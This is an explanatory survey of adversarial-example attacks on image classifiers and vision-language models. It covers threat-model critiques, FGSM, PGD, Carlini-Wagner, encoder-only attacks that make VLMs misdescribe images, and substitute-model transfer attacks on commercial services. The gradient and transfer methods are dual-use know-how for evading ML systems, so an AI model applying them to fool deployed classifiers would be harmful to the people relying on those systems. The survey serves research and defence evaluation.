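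One objection to the rule is that its closest match in the taxonomy, the indistinguishable perturbation, lacks a convincing attacker. Even if such an attacker were found, l_p norms would still be a poor measure of what people can see, as the earlier example of a one-pixel shift suggests. The mismatch is greatest for a pattern of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (255). The shift changes every value by 255, the largest possible change to that picture in any l_p norm, yet people would barely notice it. Replacing the stripes with a uniform mid-grey changes each value by only about 128, roughly half as much by l_2 or l_infinity, but removes the pattern altogether.

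Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence built for the standard rule against attackers who ignore that rule. They chose the strongest defence then known for the MNIST digits, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand l_infinity changes of up to 0.3. Other researchers had tried to break it within that limit and failed. The new attack changed background pixels by any amount but left alone every pixel within two steps of a bright part of the digit. A person could still read the digits, but robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which required no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

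None of this counts against the defence under the standard rule, because the perturbations are far over the limit, but the defence is worthless under a content-preserving rule. The result is unsurprising, as the researchers say, but it shows how little a high score under one threat model can guarantee under another.

Supporters of l_p limits can answer that such a limit is a measurable minimum requirement. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed it as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder ones. It is very convenient because each attack image keeps the label of its original, so a computer can score millions of them. Evtimov and colleagues share the doubts about its realism but acknowledge that well-studied algorithms make this threat model much easier to explore than the alternatives.

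*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that norm-bounded attackers are worth studying, that scale alone doesn't make models robust, and that a robust model can make the system around it safer. It also argues for certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation within the norm bound changes the label. Where such proofs are feasible, they could end the cycle in which each new attack breaks the previous defence.

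The argument that l_p robustness is a minimum requirement works well for a service that accepts uploaded files. Anyone who can upload a picture can upload one with tiny changes, so a model that fails under a small l_p limit also fails against a less restricted attacker. The argument is weaker for a system with its own camera. Evtimov and colleagues report that most of the attackers who matter to deployed systems can't make small, direct changes to the model's input and aren't limited to small changes either. For such a system, l_p robustness may be neither sufficient nor necessary.

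Many defences also make more mistakes on ordinary images, even if they pass the test. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures and hopes for an error. A defence that raises the ordinary error rate helps this attacker. Goodfellow, a co-author who dissented from part of the paper, suggests weighting the two kinds of error by how often an attacker is likely to be present. If an attacker is present a fraction q of the time, expected accuracy is (1 − q) times ordinary accuracy plus q times robust accuracy. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model beat an undefended one only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

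### What "white-box" and "black-box" leave out

An attacker's knowledge can include any of the following:

- Parameters: the attacker has the weights, and can compute everything the model computes, including gradients.
- Architecture: the attacker knows how the layers fit together but lacks the weights. They may know the exact design or only a list of candidates.
- Scores: each query returns the model's number for every class.
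- Labels: each query returns only the winning class.
- Training data: the attacker has the images used in training, other images from the same source, or unrelated images.
- Training method: the attacker knows the whole procedure, or only part of it, such as the loss function.
- Defence: the attacker knows the defence and its settings, the defence without its settings, or a list of possible defences.

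A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters. Researchers use "black-box" for nearly all other attackers, even though these differ widely. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 published attacks by whether the attacker can make queries before the final attempt, how much information each query returns, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. It includes a "top-k" level between returning scores for every class and returning only a label, in which the service gives scores for just the few most likely classes.

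In some papers, a "black-box" attacker has the model's gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests a defence that compresses images before classifying them. It uses "black-box" for an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists but may use the gradients of the classifier behind it. Most researchers would call this a white-box attack on an undefended model. Comparing these results with those of a label-only attack would mean comparing attackers with very different access to the model.

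### Information oracles and the attack game

Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose replacing these labels with an explicit list of what the attacker can find out. They represent each source of information as an "information extraction oracle", an imaginary device that takes a question and returns data. For example, the scores oracle takes an image and returns the model's scores for it, and the parameters oracle returns the model's weights. An oracle can also count queries, so its definition can include a limit, such as 1,000 queries.

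The framework ranks oracles by what an attacker can work out from them. One oracle dominates another if an efficient procedure can compute the second oracle's output from the first's, and no such procedure works in reverse. Scores dominate labels because anyone with all the scores can pick the class with the highest one. Labels don't determine scores, since two models can give an image the same label with different scores. Parameters dominate the combination of scores and exact architecture because an attacker who holds the weights can run the model privately. An attacker with only the scores and architecture may be able to approximate the weights well through queries, but can't always determine them exactly.

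Some oracles can't be ranked against each other, such as one that reveals the exact architecture and one that returns scores, because neither reveals what the other does. The proofs also compare oracles at equal numbers of queries, so they don't establish whether ten answers with scores help an attacker more than a million with labels.

The best possible attack can't get worse as the attacker gains information, so ordering attackers by what they know provides a check on experiments. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a better-informed attacker does worse, and treat them as evidence that the evaluation was incomplete. A common cause is a search that got stuck before finding the better-informed attacker's best image.

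The oracles then enter a game between attacker and defender, which runs as follows:

1. The defender trains a model.
2. The attacker consults the available oracles. In a grounded attack, one of them supplies a starting image and its true label, and in a targeted attack it supplies the target label as well.
3. The attacker generates candidate images and checks them with a test for whether they obey the rules, such as an l_p limit. The attacker gives up if the search starts repeating itself.
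4. The defender applies its own test to the submitted image. If the test flags the image, the attacker loses.
5. Otherwise the model classifies the image, with any defence switched on. The attacker wins if the label meets the attack's goal.

The attacker's test in step 3 can differ from the defender's in step 4, so the game can represent an attacker who only partly understands how the defender detects suspicious images.

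Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply the framework to the paper in which Madry and colleagues introduced their defence. That paper lists three black-box attackers, and in the reconstruction each has different knowledge. All three have the training data and the original training method. Two also have the model's scores and its exact architecture, while the third has only a list of candidate architectures. Two are fully aware of the defence, and one is not.

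### What the published attacks show about knowledge

To find out which information helps most, Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers, mostly recent, and selected twenty by quality and relevance. They compared untargeted attacks with small perturbations on two standard image collections: ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of photographs, and CIFAR-10, with ten classes of very small pictures. They used the success rates reported in each paper and ran no new attacks. The table gives the main averages for models without a defence.

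| What the attacker had | Success on ImageNet | Success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, sometimes with data | 97.1% to 100% | 99.96% |
| Scores from queries | 98.5% | 100% |
| Labels from queries | 99.5% | No result |
| No queries, but training data, candidate architectures and at least part of the training method | 72.4%, 79.7% and 93.5% | 92.6% |
| No queries and only unrelated data | No result | 47.2% |

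An attacker who had access to the target's parameters or could query it needed nothing else to defeat almost any undefended model. An attacker with neither kind of access had to rely on transfer, which meant training or obtaining a surrogate model and designing images to fool that model. Knowledge of the target's training data and training method mattered a great deal to these attackers, but many papers assumed they had it without saying so in the threat model.

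The best transfer attack on CIFAR-10 came within 7.3 percentage points of the best white-box attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that the transfer setting "might not be as difficult as previously thought", provided the attacker has good information about the training.

The comparison is not very reliable on finer points, because the papers differ in more than the attacker's knowledge. One ImageNet transfer attack could change each value by up to 10/256 and another by up to 8/256. A third could rewrite 1,024 pixels completely, and the limit for a fourth was not stated. Perturbations were measured by l_2 for the attack that used only labels and by l_0 for the one that used scores. Fenaux and Kerschbaum themselves call the comparison of transfer attacks "disparate", and they set aside one result of 19.1% that came from a single model.

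The table also contains a hardness inversion. The label-only attack on ImageNet did better than several attacks that had the model's parameters, even though an attacker with the parameters can also compute the labels. The extra knowledge can't have hurt those attackers, so the difference must come from the algorithms, the limits or the target models.

The algorithm alone can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Two white-box attacks on what appears to be the same defended CIFAR-10 model, which misclassified 15.1% of clean images, succeeded 21.3% and 47.0% of the time. The second attacker also knew the loss function used in training, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that this explains the gap. Similarly, Suya and colleagues built the best attack so far for services that return top-k scores, but it did worse than existing attacks that use only the predicted label, because researchers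 had put more work into the label-only case.

The claim that training data are critical rests largely on the 47.2% result for unrelated data. That attack targeted a custom model, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum classify the result as unreliable before using it in their conclusions. The figure is weak evidence that an attacker with unrelated images builds a worse surrogate, though that seems plausible.

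The evidence on defended models is weaker still. Fenaux and Kerschbaum report an average success rate of 47.5% for the one transfer attack with results on defended CIFAR-10 models, above the white-box averages of about 42%. But the five figures behind that average have a mean of 42.5%. More importantly, the transfer and white-box attacks were tested on different targets. The transfer attack succeeded 21.6% of the time on the one target defended with Madry and colleagues' method, and that model already misclassified 12.9% of clean images. The other four targets had a different defence and accounted for most of the apparent success. On this evidence, the near-parity between transfer and white-box attacks doesn't extend to well-defended models.

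Some papers had compared a new attack with older ones that were working from less information. Suya and colleagues gave one such older attack the surrogate models that its threat model permitted, and the result overturned the newer paper's claim that its attack was better. They also recommend giving competing attacks equal computing time instead of equal numbers of steps, since an attacker with a deadline cares about time. Attacks with quick steps can then take more of them and succeed more often.

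The 2025 study by Fenaux and colleagues removes many of these differences. It ran nine transfer attacks across 181 models with the same l_infinity limits, 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It also varied whether the target and the surrogate had a defence, and attackers did better when both had one or neither did. Against undefended CIFAR-10 targets, undefended surrogates reduced accuracy by 49.2 percentage points more, on average, than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended surrogate had an advantage, though of only 4.6 points. Earlier tests had used only undefended surrogates, so they could understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

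Knowing whether the target has a defence can thus change the outcome of an attack, and Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a defender may gain by keeping that fact secret. On these figures, secrecy helps most when the model has no defence. The study compares transfer attackers with one another under equal conditions, so it doesn't measure how much worse they do than an attacker who has the parameters.

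## How does an attacker who knows the whole model compute the input?

A white-box attacker can compute the model's gradient with respect to the pixels of any image and finds an adversarial example by solving an optimisation problem.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem for deep networks as follows. Given an image x, a classifier f and a chosen wrong label l, find the perturbation r that solves

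minimise ‖r‖_2 subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x_i + r_i ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.

The solution gives the closest valid image that the classifier labels l. Finding it exactly is hard, partly because a label jumps from one class to another and so has no slope for a search to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a second term to minimise:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to 0 ≤ x_i + r_i ≤ 1.

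The loss is low when the model gives label l a high probability. The constant c balances this loss against the size of the perturbation, and a larger c favours smaller perturbations. The attack uses L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses gradients to estimate how a function curves, and searches over c for a small perturbation that still produces the label. The result is an approximation because a neural network's loss isn't convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima. The method would be exact for a convex loss.

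"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports an attack that worked on every image tried, in every network studied. Against AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the attack produced a set of images that looked almost the same as the originals but all received the label "ostrich". The root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

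Random noise caused far fewer errors than computed perturbations, even when the noise was larger. Perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 made a small network trained on MNIST digits misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of them. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely reaches.

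### Why tiny changes can add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a different picture, starting from a linear classifier like the early spam filters, but with pixel values in place of words. Its score is the weighted sum w·x, and adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every value the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

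η_i = ε · sign(w_i), which raises the score by ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|) = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The limit ε doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but the change in the score grows with it.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.001, changing one value by 2/255 moves the score by less than 0.00001. If all the values change by 2/255 and each change matches the sign of its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 1.18. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 0.003. Both perturbations have the same l_infinity and l_2 norms, but the first moves the score about 388 times as far as the second typically does.

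Suppose the model converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, as two-class classifiers commonly do, and the image starts with a score of 0.5. The model then gives the correct class a probability of 62%. Lowering the score by 1.18 reduces that probability to 34% and changes the label, while random noise leaves the probability at about 62%. A greyscale MNIST digit has only 784 values, so aligned changes of the same size with the same weights would move its score by just 0.006.

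The comparison between image sizes assumes that weights stay the same size as the number of inputs, n, grows. If the weights instead shrink as 1/√n, the aligned change grows only with √n. The effect of random noise doesn't grow, so the aligned change is still larger by a factor of √n.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of its weight raised the error rate to 99%.

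### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights that connects each pixel to the score. It does have a gradient, which plays the same role for very small changes. If J is the model's loss for the true label y, then

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + η · ∇_x J(x, y).

Goodfellow and colleagues treated this approximation as exact and maximised it under an l_infinity limit, as for the linear classifier. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

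x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(x, y)).

The attacker runs the image through the model and uses back-propagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The attacker then keeps only the gradient's signs, adding ε to a pixel value where the sign is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen label and shifts the pixel values in the opposite direction, which makes that label more likely.

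In the best-known result, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to the figures reprinted in *Adversarial Examples: Opportunities and Challenges* (2018). After one FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues chose this ε to match the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers.

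With larger steps, FGSM made smaller models misclassify most images. On MNIST, ε = 0.25 gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks behave almost linearly around an image. Many networks use components chosen partly because their near-linear behaviour makes training easier. When the researchers steadily increased ε along one FGSM direction, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the network gave wrong labels over broad, continuous ranges of ε. This is evidence against the view that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

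"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports results for a radial basis function network, a less linear model that responds strongly only near certain learned points. FGSM still gave it an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. The same narrow response made the network generalise poorly, and deeper versions were difficult to train.

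### Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then takes the largest step the limit allows. If the gradient changes along the way, some of the pixel changes can make the correct label more likely. An attacker can avoid much of this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had improved FGSM in this way by 2016.

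Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this iterative attack as a way to solve the maximisation problem in the standard rule. Each step of projected gradient descent, or PGD, computes

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y))),

where x_t is the current image, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the permitted region with the nearest one inside it. Under an l_infinity limit, the projection moves any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the range. The attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 1. Under an l_2 limit, the projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε if it is too long. Despite its name, the method climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

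A toy model with three pixels shows how the steps work. Suppose it computes

g(x) = 2x_1 − x_2 + x_3 + 3·max(0, 0.45 − x_3) − 1.12

and answers "cat" if g is positive and "dog" if g is negative. The max term makes the model non-linear in the same way as the units in many deep networks. The starting image is (0.60, 0.30, 0.50), a cat with g = 0.28. The attacker has a limit of ε = 0.10 and a step size of α = 0.06. The loss for "cat" rises as g falls, so the attacker tries to lower g.

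At the start, x_3 is above 0.45, so the max term is zero and the gradient of g is (2, −1, 1). To lower g, the attacker reduces the first and third pixels by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06. This gives (0.54, 0.36, 0.44), with g = 0.07. Every value is still within 0.10 of its original, so the projection changes nothing. The model still classifies the input as "cat".

The third pixel is now below 0.45, which switches on the max term and changes the gradient to (2, −1, −2). Lowering the third pixel further would raise g, so the attacker raises it instead. The step gives (0.48, 0.42, 0.50). The first two pixels have moved 0.12, which is over the limit, so the projection returns them to 0.50 and 0.40. The final image has g = −0.02, and the model classifies it as "dog".

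| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | g | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.28 | cat |
| PGD, after one step | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.07 | cat |
| PGD, second step before projection | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.08 | dog, but over the limit |
| PGD, second step after projection | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.02 | dog |
| FGSM, one step of 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.03 | cat |

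FGSM fails under the same limit because it pushes the third pixel to 0.40, well past the point where the slope reverses. PGD also misses the best image, which has a third pixel of 0.45 and g = −0.07, because steps of 0.06 jump over that value. The step size therefore affects the result, and a later version of the attack, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs.

The gap between FGSM and PGD matters most for models with a defence. On an undefended MNIST network, FGSM alone cut accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% at a limit of 0.3, so a better attack could reduce it only slightly further. Mądry and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist changes of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage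 points.

Even a search that takes many small steps could get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated images, but the losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD does. Restarting still helped somewhat. On a defended MNIST network, 100 steps from one starting point reduced accuracy to 91.8%, and the same attack with twenty restarts reduced it to 89.3%.

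### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and maximise the loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, which fixes the wrong label and minimises the perturbation. The l_2 version of their attack solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖_2² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ).

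Here t is the target label and the Z values are the logits, the class scores before the model converts them into probabilities. With κ = 0, f is positive while any other class has a higher logit than the target, and zero otherwise. Once f is zero, raising the target's logit further no longer reduces it, so the attacker can focus on shrinking the perturbation. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, which makes the model more confident in its error.

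Carlini and Wagner kept pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searching over w, which can take any value. They used binary search to find the smallest c at which the attack succeeded, because a larger c gives more weight to reaching the target label and less to keeping the perturbation small. Their full procedure tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, for a total of up to 200,000 steps, compared with one for FGSM. The attack was still practical, since none of their runs took more than a few minutes per image.

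Much of the improvement came from using logits instead of probabilities. When a model is confident, the target's probability is close to zero and barely changes with the pixels. For one probability-based objective, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the clean image and about one half near the adversarial image. A value of c large enough to start the search is then far too large near the end. In their comparison of seven objectives on MNIST, the logit-based one always reached a randomly chosen target label, while three probability-based ones did so in only 44% to 55% of cases under the same search. They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but in their table it always succeeded, with perturbations about a quarter larger than those of the best objective.

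Using logits also let Carlini and Wagner's attacks defeat defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the logits so large that the gradients of the probabilities were usually rounded to zero, which made several earlier attacks fail. The gradients of the logits were still usable, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image.

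Carlini and Wagner's l_0 attack repeatedly runs their l_2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, and restores it, until restoring another would make the attack fail. For l_infinity, minimising the largest change directly makes the search oscillate, because each step penalises only the pixel that has changed most. They instead penalised every change above a threshold and gradually lowered the threshold.

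"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compares its l_infinity attack with FGSM and iterative FGSM on Inception-v3, using 1,000 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly. The perturbation sizes below are averages over successful attacks, on a scale where one 8-bit step is about 0.004.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
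| FGSM | 100%, size 0.004 | 2%, size 0.064 | 0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100%, size 0.004 | 99%, size 0.01 | 98%, size 0.03 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100%, size 0.004 | 100%, size 0.006 | 100%, size 0.01 |

If the attacker will accept any wrong label, the simplest method works as well as the most elaborate one. For a targeted attack, the iterative search accounts for nearly all of the improvement in success rate, and the better objective mainly makes the perturbation smaller. Carlini and Wagner write that flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel can give an image any desired label. The averages in the table don't support that for every target, because flipping the lowest bit changes a pixel by one 8-bit step, while a random target needed about one and a half steps and the least likely label about two and a half.

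Rounding pixels to 8-bit values can erase part of a perturbation this small. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result and, where rounding made the attack fail, adjusted single pixel values until it worked again. They report success rates for the rounded images.

### Where the linear account falls short

The linear account predicts that a network behaves like a linear function between an image and its adversarial version. When Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from clean images to adversarial ones, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

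*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account's basic assumption more strictly. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a very large number of small regions, and their slope changes at the boundaries. If the linear account were true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They did not, and non-linearity was significantly greater in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption.

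That verdict seems slightly too strong, because a path can cross many boundaries and still be nearly straight overall. The targeted results on Inception-v3 are a bigger problem for the idea that the network is close to linear over the whole distance. If it were, a single step in the right direction should do almost as well as many small ones, but FGSM reached a random target 2% of the time and its iterative version 99%. Mądry and colleagues also found that successful perturbations matched the original gradient less and less as the perturbation limit grew, and that some pointed against it. For small limits, they found the loss linear enough that FGSM came close to PGD.

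The linear account explains why many tiny changes can have a large combined effect, and why random noise doesn't. It is a much less reliable guide to which changes work best in a deep network. It also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people ignore. A later explanation is that models rely on predictive features in the data that people don't notice.

### Newer attacks on image classifiers

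PGD maximises the loss for the true label, but a higher loss doesn't always mean the classifier gets the image wrong. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a ten-class classifier and two versions of one image, both within an l_infinity limit of 8/255. In the first version, the true label has a probability of 30.25% and the most probable wrong label has 20.24%, so the attack fails despite a loss of 1.196. In the second, the true label has 34.74% and a wrong label has 57.45%, so the attack succeeds with a lower loss of 1.057.

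With ten classes, a correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one, because the true label can rank first with any probability above 10% if the rest is spread evenly enough. This can't happen with two classes, where the other class ranks first whenever the true label's probability is below 50%. Mądry and colleagues' evidence that restarts reach similar losses therefore doesn't establish that PGD finds every available error.

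Liu and colleagues propose maximising the gap between the strongest wrong label and the true one. Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization, first reduces the true label's probability, then lowers the probabilities of the lower-ranked labels in turn so that the strongest wrong label's probability rises. They report that it is stronger and more computationally efficient than earlier gradient attacks.

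The basic idea is older than their presentation suggests, since Carlini and Wagner's f already compares the target class with the highest-scoring other class. Such a comparison doesn't always make an attack stronger. On Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps of ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 45.8%, while 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's objective reduced it only to 46.8%. Different objectives can fail on different images, which is one reason that testers of defences run several attacks and count an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

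### Open models that describe images

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and produces a text answer. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called embeddings, a projection module converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every stage has gradients, so an attacker with the parameters can compute how changes to the pixels affect the output.

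NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates such an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google. Given a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model answered "stop". The attack used projected gradient descent (PGD) to raise the logit for "go" relative to the logit for "stop". After four steps "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, but after eight "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1. The model acts as a classifier with one class per token, so an attacker can also target an answer the application's designer never planned for, such as "eject". This is a single demonstration with no reported success rate.

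Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested four open models on a larger scale and left the language model out of the attack entirely. If v is the vision encoder, their targeted attack solves

minimise the mean squared difference between v(x′) and v(x_target) subject to ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε,

where x_target is a picture of whatever the attacker wants the model to describe. The untargeted version pushes v(x′) as far as possible from v(x). It starts from a very slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the original itself the difference is zero and has no slope. The encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters, so this costs much less than computing gradients through the whole model.

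The researchers ran 50 steps of iterative FGSM on 1,000 randomly paired ImageNet pictures. They prompted each model for a one-sentence description and used a separate language model to check whether two descriptions had the same meaning. The table gives average success rates over four runs.

| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Untargeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
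| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

In one targeted example at ε = 0.05, Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance. Most targeted attempts are harder because images and targets are paired at random, so the attacker may have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp.

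These limits are large. On a 0–1 pixel scale, 0.05 is nearly 13/255, compared with the 8/255 common in CIFAR-10 experiments, and 0.20 is 51/255, which would often be visible. The success rates also depend on the judge, since one that too often calls two sentences different would inflate the untargeted results and lower the targeted ones.

Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision "highly robust" to targeted attacks, but the evidence for this is weak. The attack's success rate stayed at about 2% when the perturbation limit rose from 0.05 to 0.20. The larger limit allows every perturbation the smaller one does and many more, so a good search would normally succeed more often. The search may have missed images that would have worked, especially since the same encoder attack disrupted at least 93% of Phi's descriptions when any wrong description counted as a success. A test that also computes gradients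 through Phi's language model could help show whether the model is robust or the attack was weak.

A larger language model may offer little protection. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes earlier PGD tests on LLaVA and other open models, in which neither a larger language model nor a higher-resolution encoder improved robustness. This fits with Zini and colleagues' results, since their attack does not use the language model. They note that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen has the same vision encoder as the 3-billion-parameter version they attacked, so an attacker could compute the same perturbation for both.

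## How can an image built against one model fool another?

Adversarial examples can transfer even between models that share no parameters. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this in 2013 with networks that classified MNIST digits, including some trained on separate parts of the data. An attacker without the target's parameters can therefore obtain or train a surrogate model, compute an adversarial example against it with a white-box method, and submit the result to the target.

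### Training a substitute from the target's labels

The easiest surrogate to get is a public network that does the same job. If none is suitable, the attacker can train one on the target's own answers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with a target that returned only labels. For a digit classifier, their procedure runs as follows:

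1. Collect a few suitable images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the surrogate, which they call a substitute, on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one, x_new = x + λ · sign(∇_x F_c(x)), where F_c is the substitute's output for the label c that the target gave x, and λ is the step size.
5. Add the new images to the collection and return to step 2.

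Each round doubles the collection, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, and the target's labels for them help locate the boundaries between classes. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. The number, type and size of the substitute's layers made relatively little difference.

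The researchers then computed adversarial examples on the substitutes and submitted them to three commercial services. A deep network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, although the substitutes for those two were logistic regressions, a kind of linear classifier. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the Amazon and Google attacks took 800 queries each. It also reports transfer between different kinds of model, including neural networks, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

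The researchers had created the models on their own accounts with the commercial services. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) object that the attackers controlled the training and test data, which were small collections of digits and road signs. The Google service was the Prediction API, which customers trained on their own data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes it from Google Cloud Vision, which Google had already trained on a large amount of its own data. The 2016 results show that an attacker can imitate a small classifier with little effort, but they are weak evidence about how hard it is to imitate a general photo-labelling service.

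### Transfer between ImageNet networks

Liu and colleagues tested transfer on larger models. Using 100 images that five public ImageNet networks all classified correctly, they computed untargeted adversarial examples against each network and tested them on the other four. Every adversarial example fooled the network it was built against. Across the 20 pairs of source and target networks, the transfer success rate ranged from 61% to 95% and averaged about 80%.

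These perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, compared with 1.7 in Szegedy and colleagues' attack on AlexNet. Perturbations below 2 still fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly, probably because they only just crossed its boundary between classes.

Targeted attacks were much less successful. The existing methods used one surrogate, and a second network almost never gave their images the chosen label. Suppose an attacker perturbs a picture of a dog until the surrogate labels it "wolf", but the target labels it "fox". This succeeds as an untargeted attack, which only needs changes that make both networks less likely to label the picture "dog", but fails as a targeted attack, which needs changes that make both label it "wolf".

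### Averaging over models and transformations

Liu and colleagues' remedy was to attack several surrogates at once. For a target label t, their method solves

minimise −log(α_1 p_1(t | x′) + … + α_k p_k(t | x′)) + λ‖x′ − x‖,

where p_i is the probability that surrogate i gives to t, and the weights α_i add up to 1. For the first time, a large proportion of targeted images kept their label on a network outside the group. Both targeted and untargeted images also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier. The researchers knew neither its model nor its training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's.

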